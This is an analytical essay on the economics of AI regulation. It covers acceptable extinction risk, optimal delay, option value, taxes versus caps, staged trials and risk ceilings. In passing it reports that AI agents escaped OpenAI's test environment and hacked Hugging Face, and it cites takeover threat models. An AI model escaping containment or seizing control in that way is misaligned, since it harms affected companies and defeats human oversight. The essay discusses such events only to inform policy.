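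The 0.28% figure depends heavily on how the model values life. The published results imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption in this case, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. People would then already enjoy more than 99% of the greatest possible utility, so AI could add almost nothing. Using Jones's value of 6 and keeping everything else the same raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

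Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption a planner who is certain to get advanced AI would give up to make it safe. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% every year, forever, to avoid an immediate 10% risk of extinction.

The same planner would accept a 45% risk to get AI in the first place because 30% annual growth for a century would make people about ten trillion times richer. A planner who expects that growth should accept a large risk to reach it and also spend a lot to protect it. If growth slowed after a few decades, both the acceptable risk and the justified spending would fall.

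They then consider a hazard that rises with economic growth but never exceeds one in a million per year. They report that a planner with logarithmic utility would give up about 1% of consumption each year to remove this hazard if growth is 30% and the discount rate is 3%. With 40% growth and a 0.2% discount rate, the planner would give up 86%.

These two figures appear too high. Putting a hazard of one in a million into the paper's formula gives about 0.1% and 19%, while the published figures fit a hazard of about one in 100,000. Under the corrected figures, a very patient planner would still pay a great deal to remove a risk that most people would ignore.

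### What delay costs people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is deciding whether to have risky surgery. Launching a superintelligence might kill everyone, but it might also cure most of what people die of now.

Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. They could then expect to live for another 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

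(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If the superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

These limits compare launching immediately with never launching. But a government might be able to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of a catastrophic launch starts at p₀ and declines at a rate r. The delay that maximizes life expectancy is

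t = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Roughly speaking, people should wait for as long as another year of safety work lowers the risk by more than their chance of dying during that year.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
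| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Bostrom's death rate is too high, which overstates the harm of waiting. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but only about 0.8% of the world's population does. Most people who have 40 years left are unlikely to die in the next few. With a death rate of 0.8%, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 11 years instead of 8 months. The best delay would really be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because people now alive become more likely to die as they age.

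Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the system they are trying to make safe. He therefore favors moving quickly until that system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. This plan requires developers to contain the system while they study it, and OpenAI failed to contain the agents that hacked Hugging Face.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends no particular policy, and in an introductory note to the online version he emphasizes that choosing the best timing overall would require considering other factors. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by driving research into secret military programs.

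### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Bostrom counts ordinary deaths as a harm of delay, but delay might also increase the risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that stagnation isn't safe if dangerous technologies already exist. Technological progress could provide defenses against them.

Their model separates two kinds of danger, as Goff (2025) explains. A *state risk* applies in every year that society stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear war is an example, since it could happen in any year while the weapons exist. A *transition risk* comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established.

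If technology advances twice as fast, society spends half as long at each level, which halves the total state risk. Growth can also help because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The yearly hazard may then rise at first and later fall. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists use for inequality and pollution.

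With transition risk, by contrast, if an invention is equally dangerous at any speed of development, faster progress only brings the same danger forward. But hurried developers may skip tests. According to a passage from the paper that appears in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), speed increases transition risk only if doubling the rate of experimentation more than doubles the yearly hazard.

In an invented example, s is the speed of progress, with 1 as the current speed. The total state risk on the way to some safer level of technology is 2%/s, and the total transition risk is 8% · s. At the current speed, they add up to 10%. At half the speed, each is 4%, so the total falls to 8%. At a quarter of the speed, the state risk is 8% and the transition risk is 2%, so the total is back to 10%. Slowing down reduces the total risk only up to a point, and stopping completely would leave society exposed to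 the state risk indefinitely.

How far this supports faster AI development depends on the size of the two risks. Growiec and Prettner think the extinction risk from AI is several orders of magnitude larger than the other risks it might remove. If the state risk in the example were 0.02% per second instead of 2%, the best speed would be a twentieth of the current speed.

The 2024 result also concerns speeding up technology as a whole, whereas a rule on frontier models would mainly slow one dangerous technology. A participant in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that unsafe AI benefits more than safe AI from extra computing power and people. If he is right, general economic growth could increase the danger even without a special push for AI.

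### Discounting and future generations

All these results depend on how much the future counts. Saving a life a century from now counts for about 5% as much as saving one today at an annual discount rate of 3%, and about 37% as much at a rate of 1%. Economists discount partly because people are impatient and partly because society might not survive to enjoy a later benefit. Many philosophers reject impatience as a reason to discount benefits to other people, since being born later doesn't make a person's life less valuable.

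A higher discount rate can favor waiting longer to use AI. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. This is because most of the benefit would be extra centuries of life, which discounting makes less valuable, while a failed launch would kill people immediately.

Giving more weight to future generations can also raise or lower the acceptable risk. In Jones's calculation with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more of the future is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too, and there would be more of them since Jones keeps the birth rate constant. In his simpler example with a fixed number of births,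 doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%.

These high figures apply only to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If society could adopt the same AI a few years later at lower risk, future generations would still get the longer lives, and only people who died during the delay would miss out.

Suppose that a successful AI would save everyone who would otherwise die, and that about 0.8% of people die each year. If only people alive today count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the extinction risk by at least 0.8 percentage points. If ten times as many future people also count equally, a reduction of about 0.07 points is enough. Concern for future generations is therefore a strong reason to accept a delay that lowers the risk, but it doesn't necessarily support giving up advanced AI forever.

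### How much risk a rule must remove

A government can use these models to test a proposed rule. If it values a life at $10 million, lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the 340 million people in the United States.

Light rules can pass this test easily. If audits and incident reports cost $1 billion, they need to lower the risk by only about one in 3.4 million, even if Americans pay the whole cost and only American lives count. Almost any estimate of the danger would justify them, provided they have some effect. But rules that are worth their cost can still leave most of the risk in place.

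A pause must reduce the risk of extinction by much more to be worthwhile if AI is producing rapid growth. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 10%, and a year's pause would leave consumption 8% lower in every later year. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the pause must lower the extinction risk by about 1.3 percentage points, which is about a quarter of the total if that risk is 5%. If AI would add only one percentage point to growth, a reduction of 0.17 points would be enough. These figures leave out deaths that AI could have prevented during the pause, which would raise the required reduction. They also ignore that extra consumption matters less as people get richer, which would lower it.

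Jones notes that the benefits and dangers probably go together, because an AI that could transform the economy is also more likely to be able to cause human extinction. A government therefore shouldn't combine optimists' growth forecasts with the risk estimates of people who expect AI to change little. It could, however, try to keep most of the benefits while reducing the danger by restricting only the most dangerous work. If a rule prevented a tenth of the added growth instead of all of it, the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify the rule would fall from 1.3 percentage points to about 0.13.

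The models provide little evidence on whether a real rule would achieve these reductions. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to let society pause while safety improved, and corrected code released in 2025 showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, a pause without safety progress is almost always a mistake. The case for a strict rule is much stronger if the government can say what developers will do during the delay and why that should make the next system safer. Supporters of a permanent ban must also show that no realistic amount of safety work would ever reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

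## Acting now or waiting for better evidence

A rule that would do more good than harm can still be worth postponing. If a government expects to know much more about the dangers of AI in a year or two, it may do better to wait than to act on today's guesses. In the 1970s, economists studying decisions about forests worked out the value of keeping such a choice open.

*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) looked more generally at activities that do irreversible damage to nature.

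Suppose a government can clear a forest for farmland today, or keep it and decide again later. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to hold something valuable, such as useful genetic material, and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. These payoffs come from the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*. Suppose also that the two cases are equally likely and that clearing the forest today is worth 200.

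If the government had to make a final decision now, it would clear the forest, because keeping it is worth only 190 on average. But if it waits until it knows what the forest holds, it can keep a valuable forest (320) or clear an ordinary one (140), which averages 230. Waiting is therefore worth 30 more than clearing it immediately, and this difference is the option value. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

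Waiting has this value only if the government will learn something, and even then the value can be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries.

### Irreversibility on both sides

People who want strict AI rules can compare releasing a dangerous system to clearing the forest. Their opponents can say the same of a new regulatory regime, which costs a lot to set up and may be hard to remove.

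*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) combines both kinds of irreversibility in one example. A rule costs $2 billion and stops a pollutant that builds up in the environment. Each ton now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, society will learn whether the figure from then on is $10 or $30, with equal odds. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the rule's benefits are worth $2.5 billion, so the government should adopt it. But the government does slightly better by waiting ten years and adopting the rule only if the damage turns out to be high.

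| Version of the example | What early action wastes, on average | What early action saves, on average | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $1.33 billion | $1.24 billion | Wait |
| The pollutant clears half as fast | $1.33 billion | $1.49 billion | Act now |
| The government can recover 90% of the rule's cost | $0.73 billion | $0.82 billion | Act now |
| The damage will be $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30 | $1.33 billion | $0.82 billion | Wait |

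The third row matters most for AI policy. Making a rule easier to undo strengthens the case for adopting it early, even if the evidence of danger stays the same. A limit on training that expires after six months is therefore easier to justify than a permanent agency with the power to limit training.

Some harms from restricting AI would remain after a government lifted the restriction, including the deaths of patients during the delay and the gains of a rival that had caught up. Politics can also make a rule permanent in practice. *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* notes that in environmental models, sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than irreversible damage to nature.

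In the last row of the table, the average damage is the same as in the original and the worst case is worse, yet the case for waiting is stronger. If the damage turns out to be $40, the government can still adopt the rule in year ten, having suffered only ten years of extra pollution. If the damage turns out to be zero, a government that acted early has wasted $2 billion. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", because only the good outcome affects the value of waiting. The principle doesn't carry over to extinction, because a government that waited might not survive to adopt the rule in year ten.

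### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting has option value only if a government can still act later. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, doubted that it usually can. He wrote of young technologies that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies his words to AI. By the time people know what harm a technology does, it has become too much a part of society and the economy to change easily.

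A technology gets harder to control partly because people come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how a technology gains groups with an interest in keeping it. With AI, these could include investors, companies that build products on a model, and hospitals that have reorganized their work around one. Control over an open-weight model can be lost on the day it is released.

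*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that the case for a strict measure can weaken as the evidence improves. Closing a border works best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. A month later they know far more, but closing the border may achieve little.

Officials who act early may regulate the wrong thing. Collingridge therefore recommended decisions that people could reverse and correct, rather than better forecasting, so that they would keep control of a technology even after it matured.

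### A worked example

This illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose there is a probability p that AI is heading for a catastrophe, which would cost L. Strict rules cost C and prevent the catastrophe with probability e. If the government waits and the danger is real, a usable warning comes in time with probability q, and the government then adopts the same rules. For now, assume there are no false alarms.

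If the government acts now, its expected cost is C + p · (1 − e) · L. If it waits, it pays for the rules only after a warning, but suffers the full loss if no warning comes. Its expected cost is then

p · q · [C + (1 − e) · L] + p · (1 − q) · L

Acting now is cheaper when

p · e · (1 − q) · L > (1 − p · q) · C

The left side is the loss that early rules would prevent but waiting would not. The right side is the money that waiting saves, because a government that waits usually never has to pay for the rules.

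The table assumes that the rules prevent half of catastrophes (e = 50%). It shows how large the loss must be, as a multiple of C, for acting now to be better than waiting.

| Chance of a usable warning (q) | p = 0.4% | p = 5% | p = 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 40 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 998 | 78 | 23 |
| 80% | 2,492 | 192 | 54.5 |
| 95% | 9,962 | 762 | 212 |
| 100% | Waiting always wins | Waiting always wins | Waiting always wins |

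The three values of p are close to the superforecasters' median, the AI researchers' median and the AI researchers' mean. q can matter nearly as much as p, though people argue mostly about p. Someone who puts the danger at 16% and expects a warning 80% of the time needs a larger loss to justify acting now than someone who puts the danger at 5% and expects no warning.

The ratio of L to C depends on the rule. In the earlier calculation with rapid growth, a year's pause was worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1.3 percentage points, so the loss from extinction is about 77 times the loss from the pause. If p is 5% and the pause would halve it, acting now is better if the chance of a usable warning is below about 49%. For a rule that gives up a tenth as much growth, the ratio is about 770, and acting now is better unless that chance exceeds about 95%.

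A warning is usable only if officials believe it and have the power to respond. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were warnings in the ordinary sense, but by December they had led to little more than two non-binding declarations. If governments tend to respond this way, someone who thinks a clear warning is likely should still set q well below that likelihood.

### False alarms, slow negotiations and bad early rules

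The next table starts from p = 5%, e = 50% and q = 80%, and changes one assumption at a time to show which ones matter.

| Changed assumption | How many times larger than C the loss must be |
|---|---|
| None | 192 |
| False alarms occur in 20% of cases where AI is harmless | 154 |
| The same, but officials ignore half of all alarms | 59 |
| Rules take two years to negotiate, and only 30% of catastrophes give that much warning | 56 |
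| Rules adopted after a warning work half as well, because AI is entrenched | 64 |
| The government recovers half of C if AI proves harmless | 97 |
| Rules adopted now work half as well, because officials know too little | Waiting always wins |

False alarms make waiting less attractive, because a government that waits may still adopt unnecessary rules. In the second row, only 17% of alarms are real. Officials who have responded to several false alarms may ignore later ones, which weakens the case for waiting more than the unnecessary rules do.

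Slow negotiations do similar damage. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. The Council of Europe's AI convention had one ratification two years after it opened for signature. A treaty that slow would come too late even if governments began negotiating on the first day of those 18 months.

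Slow negotiations also make acting now less effective. If a fifth of catastrophes would strike during two years of talks that began today, the 56 in the table rises to about 79. Governments can avoid part of this problem by negotiating before they decide whether to restrict anything. Talks and draft rules cost far less than the rules themselves, and completing them early, perhaps with a trigger already written into law, makes a late warning more useful.

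The last row shows the best argument for waiting. If an early rule would prevent a quarter of catastrophes and a better-informed one would prevent half, a government with an 80% chance of a usable warning should wait, however large the loss. A strict rule targeted at the wrong danger can therefore be a mistake even when extinction is at stake. Entrenchment favors acting now, because if delay halves the rules' effectiveness, acting now can be better even when a warning is certain.

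### Learning while time passes

The chance of a warning is fixed in these calculations, but how much a government learns may depend on how fast it lets AI spread. Economists have modeled learning in three ways. In the first, it depends only on how much time passes.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, a disaster occurs at a random time and harms the sectors that have switched, some of which can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the flaw exists.

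A sector should switch when its extra output this year exceeds

μ · λ · η · (the long-run loss from being stuck)

Here μ is the current probability that the flaw exists, λ is the yearly chance that an existing flaw causes the disaster, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so the chance of a sector getting stuck with a harmful technology is about 0.5% in the first year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

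The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and to add others slowly at first, then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth calls for more caution because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Companies left to themselves would adopt it too quickly, since they bear only part of the damage.

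The 40 and 60 years depend on the example's assumptions, so they are not a schedule for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume in this example that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so sectors give up very little by waiting in the early years. The model also requires the new technology's growth rate to stay below the discount rate, which is 4% in the example, so it can't be used for the 10% or 30% growth that some economists consider possible with advanced AI.

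Several other assumptions make the model a poor fit for extinction:

- **People survive the disaster.** The damage is one to five times a sector's output, and many sectors go back to the old technology afterward. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that existential risk may need a different treatment of damage.
- **Only users are at risk.** Keeping AI out of hospitals and banks protects those sectors in the model. It would not protect anyone from a system that escaped from a laboratory before any customer had used it.
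- **The yearly chance of disaster is constant if the flaw exists.** Quiet years are then good evidence of safety. If the danger appears only above some level of capability, years without a catastrophe from weaker models say little about the next one.

The model still supports keeping AI out of the most dangerous uses at first. When the risk is extinction, the most dangerous use may be developing more capable AI.

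### Learning from use

A government learns nothing about a harm by waiting if the harm appears only when people use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) gives an example from education, where a laboratory test might show that AI makes students' work harder to assess, but not whether it would eventually help them learn in new ways.

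Gans's model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b for each unit of adoption, but does damage d, which is larger than b, if it turns out to be harmful. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the second period equals the share of the economy that adopted it in the first, so adopting AI more slowly also slows learning about whether it is harmful.

Suppose b is 1, d is 5, and benefits in the second period count for 90% as much as benefits in the first. Without any learning, society should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 20%. If it can learn from use and then reverse course, it should adopt AI fully at any probability up to about 32%. It accepts an expected loss at first because it may discover that AI is safe. (The formula in the 2024 manuscript has a sign error and would give 46%.)

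If adoption is irreversible, society should usually adopt AI partially. At a 15% probability of harm, it should adopt AI in about 73% of the economy at first, whereas without learning it would adopt it everywhere. At 22%, it should adopt AI in about 44%, whereas without learning it would avoid AI altogether. Gans compares these results with what he calls "lab learning", in which tests reveal harm without anyone adopting the technology.

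| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| From laboratory tests | No change | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Gans is persuasive about harms such as job losses and poor schooling, which people can notice and respond to. He sets aside catastrophic risk from much more capable AI. He has to, because in his model a society that discovers harm in the first period always reaches the second, and nobody could respond if the first clear sign of harm were extinction. Partial adoption also wouldn't limit the damage in the way Gans assumes, since a system that 44% of the economy uses could still kill everyone.

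That leaves laboratory tests as the safer way to learn about the risk of extinction, although they have become less reliable now that models often recognize them. Tests can also be dangerous. When agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face, people learned something that a well-contained experiment might have missed, but the escape put a real company at risk. Learning from the development of frontier models is therefore partly like learning from their use, even if the developer never releases them.

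### A limit on the speed of scaling

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that learns both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. In each period the company decides how far to scale up, and it can never scale back down. The regulator knows no more than the company and often less. The company cares too little about possible harm to others, or gains more than its share from success.

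The regulator first works out how far it would scale the technology in each period if it were in charge, using only what it knows. It then makes that level a cap, which the company may stay below, and adjusts future caps as evidence comes in.

For example, a regulator might allow a scale of 10 this year and, if all goes well, 20 next year. If the company sees worrying results in its private tests, it may stop at 10. The regulator can accept that decision without seeing the tests, because a company more willing than society to take risks would slow down only for a good reason. If the private tests look excellent, the company still can't exceed 20, so society loses some benefits. But on average, society does at least as well as it would if the regulator controlled the technology itself.

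Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule offers a better guarantee than the cap when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would always have reason to keep. That matters because a company may ignore a rule that it expects the regulator to abandon.

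This "worst case" is the worst company the regulator might face, not the worst thing AI might do. The regulator still weights the possible harm by its probability and gives it a finite value. If it badly underestimates the danger, it will set the cap too high, and people will die even though the guarantee holds.

Irreversibility also limits what the cap can do, because after bad news the regulator can stop further scaling but can't undo what the company has already built. A cap on the speed of scaling thus protects people from extinction only if some evidence of danger appears before scaling reaches the fatal level. If no sign of danger appears until a model is too powerful to stop, slower scaling delays the catastrophe without making it less likely.

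The paper briefly considers another benefit of going slowly, which is that researchers may make the technology safer in the meantime. Its results still hold if a dangerous technology can become safe over time but is less likely to do so at larger scales. This is the better reason to slow down when warnings are unlikely, because safety research can help even if nobody ever learns how dangerous the original system was. But Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger such research removes, and regulators must write their rules before they know.

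Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from scaling. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident. Their point about learning is still a good one, since researchers could not have studied the newest models' behavior without building them. But a good outcome doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking, and if AI had caused human extinction, nobody would have survived to judge that the pause was right.

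Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where to set the cap, who should set it or how to enforce it. They also model only one company. If a rival the regulator couldn't control kept scaling, the regulator would lose the option to stop development, which the cap was meant to preserve.

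## Choosing between taxes, test periods, risk limits and pauses

A government that decides to act now still has to choose what kind of rule to use. It could tax risky work, have developers test a model on a small group first, require them to reserve part of their compute for safety research, cap the risk they create, or order them to stop. Some of these rules depend on measurements that nobody can yet make well, and the strictest rule is not the hardest to enforce.

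### Taxes and caps

A company that pays a tax equal to the harm it does to others will do risky work only when the work is worth more than the harm. The main attraction of a tax is that officials don't need to know what the work is worth. But Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a cap can do better when officials set the rule in advance and may misjudge what the work is worth to the company.

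Let c be the rate at which each extra unit of risky work becomes less valuable to the company, and d the rate at which each extra unit becomes more harmful. If σ² is the variance of the officials' error about the company's gains, the best tax beats the best cap by an average of

σ² · (c − d) / (2c²)

A cap is better when this is negative, which happens when harm rises more steeply than the company's gains fall.

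For example, officials might expect a company's 50th risky experiment to be worth $50 million and each further one to be worth $1 million less, but know that all these values could be $10 million higher or lower. They think the 50th experiment does $50 million of harm, so they consider a tax of $50 million per experiment or a cap of 50 experiments. Under the tax, the company runs 60 experiments if the values are higher and 40 if they are lower. If every experiment does $50 million of harm, both numbers are right, and the cap wastes $50 million on average. But if each experiment does $4 million more harm than the one before, the 60th does $90 million of harm. The tax then wastes $160 million on average and the cap $10 million.

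AI might do little harm up to some level of capability and enormous harm above it. A tax that is slightly too low could let a company cross that level, while a cap set below it would not. The case for a cap weakens if officials have little idea where the level is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide range, each increase in capability within that range adds the same expected harm, so d is zero and the formula favors a tax. The formula favors a cap when officials know roughly where the danger begins but not how much a company would gain by approaching it.

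A tax also has to be based on something officials can measure. They can count chips, and Jones ends his paper on safety spending by asking whether a tax on chips should fund safety research. But if all chips were taxed, a company would pay as much tax on chips it used to study a model's safety as on chips it used to train a more dangerous model.

### When a developer thinks its model is safe

Taxes have another weakness if developers are more optimistic than the government. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer can release an AI to everyone at once or test it on a limited number of users first. Each user benefits from the AI, but their use may harm everyone else.

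In an invented example, a developer charges each user $10, which is what the AI is worth to the user. The government thinks there is a 10% chance that each user will cause $200 of harm to others. The expected harm of $20 exceeds the benefit, so the government doesn't want the AI released. The developer puts the chance at 2%. If a tax makes it pay for whatever harm occurs, it expects to pay $4 on each $10 sale, so it releases the AI. A developer who is certain that its AI is harmless would ignore such a tax, however high the rate.

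The government could instead tax the release in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. A high enough tax would stop the release, but the government may want a trial, because a trial would show who is right about the harm. At the same tax, an optimistic developer would want a larger trial than a worried one, because it expects good news. The right tax therefore depends on what the developer believes. If officials ask, the developer has a reason to exaggerate its worries, because worried developers would pay less.

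Guerreiro and colleagues show that a rule with two stages avoids this problem:

1. The government allows a full release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Otherwise it limits the number of people who can take part in a trial.
2. After the trial, it looks at the results and either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI.

Officials don't need to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer will sell up to the limit. The rule also works when the damage could exceed the developer's revenue. Financial regulators already do something similar. Britain's introduced supervised trials in 2015, and more than 50 others have since adopted them.

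The two-stage rule is best when judged by the government's beliefs, so if the developer was right, it delays a harmless product. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on actual harm work well when developers know much more than officials, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can make developers pay.

### Whether a trial can contain an extreme risk

In this model, harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a trial with 1% of the population does about 1% of the harm of a full release. That assumption is reasonable for fraud or bad advice, but it doesn't hold if one user is enough to create a pathogen or one copy of an AI model is enough to escape.

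The second stage also depends on the government being able to withdraw the AI. Guerreiro and colleagues briefly consider a release that nobody can reverse. A trial then has no value, and the government can only allow or forbid each model based on what it already knows. Their rule becomes a licensing requirement, which could be very strict. If an AI is worth $10,000 to each person and the government values a life at $10 million, it should forbid the AI when the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 0.1%.

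A developer can avoid exposing users to a model by testing it inside the company, but the test environment then has to keep the model from getting out. OpenAI's test environment failed to contain the agents that hacked Hugging Face.

Even a mandatory test can have little effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The center couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The test would be effective only if the center had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants governments to go further and block or reverse the release of models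 that fail to meet high safety standards.

### Four ways to pace development

Rules about release leave a company free to build more dangerous models for its own use. The AI Futures Project proposes four rules that would also restrict what happens inside the company.

| Rule | Example | What auditors must check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute serves customers and at least 25% goes to published safety research | How the company uses its chips, and whether it publishes the research | Companies may do capability research under the name of safety |
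| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | What each model is working on | The boundary of "AI research" is unclear |
| Risk ceiling | Each company creates less than a 1% existential risk per month | Everything that affects the company's risk | Assessors may be wrong, biased or under pressure |
| Pause | All compute serves customers | That no chips train or improve models | Companies may prepare training data for later, and people can still make existing models more efficient |

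The group would start with the pause because it is the easiest to enforce. An auditor who finds any frontier training has found a violation. The risk ceiling would come last, after assessors had time to prepare.

The publication requirement in the compute floors is meant to spare auditors from judging what counts as safety research, which is hard because much research advances both safety and capabilities. A company that used the reserved chips to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But researchers might avoid using the company's best models and methods in their experiments to keep them secret, which would make the safety work less relevant.

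The rule on older models has the largest effect if AI greatly speeds up AI research. People who doubt it will should therefore expect the rule to be a small burden, so they may find it easier to accept. The public would also get to use new models before companies used them to build the next ones.

The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be best, because it rewards anything that makes a company safer. A company could stay under the ceiling by choosing a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily, or by withdrawing a model that it caught misbehaving. Compute floors, by contrast, slow careful and careless companies alike. But a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and it would be hard to prove that the assessors were biased.

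The 1% in the example is very high compared with the limit in US aviation rules, which the group cites as allowing at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. In the group's example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and the ceiling lowers this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Spread over three companies and the months of development, that 40% is roughly 1% per company per month. The group warns that even this limit might be extremely hard to meet while AI is changing so fast.

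### Amodei's case for more time

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could learn little about these dangers by studying them. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

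He is also more worried than before. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

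Anthropic has set itself some limits. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026). Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that the company has delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving over 100 staff to safety work.

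In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but they find other parts of the argument for deliberately slowing AI less clear. They recommend measures that they expect governments would have little reason to regret, whether or not that argument is right.

Amodei's argument depends on how much safer a year of research would make AI. He gives reasons for optimism but no estimate. A regulator who promises to limit both risk and delay needs that estimate.

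### What a risk ceiling requires

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The model starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The monthly hazard is

(h + k · v) · e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of running the current model, v is the speed at which capability grows, and k is the danger of each step up in capability. Safety research increases S, the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both h and k.

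The regulator makes two promises. The hazard from the three leading companies together will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% per company. And no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise take the lead. Gan works out whether anyone can keep both promises:

1. Without safety research, the danger of running the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. If it stayed at 2.82 for a month, the chance of a catastrophe in that month would be 94%.)
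2. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. If the company used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months. The full reduction would take at least 17.2 months.
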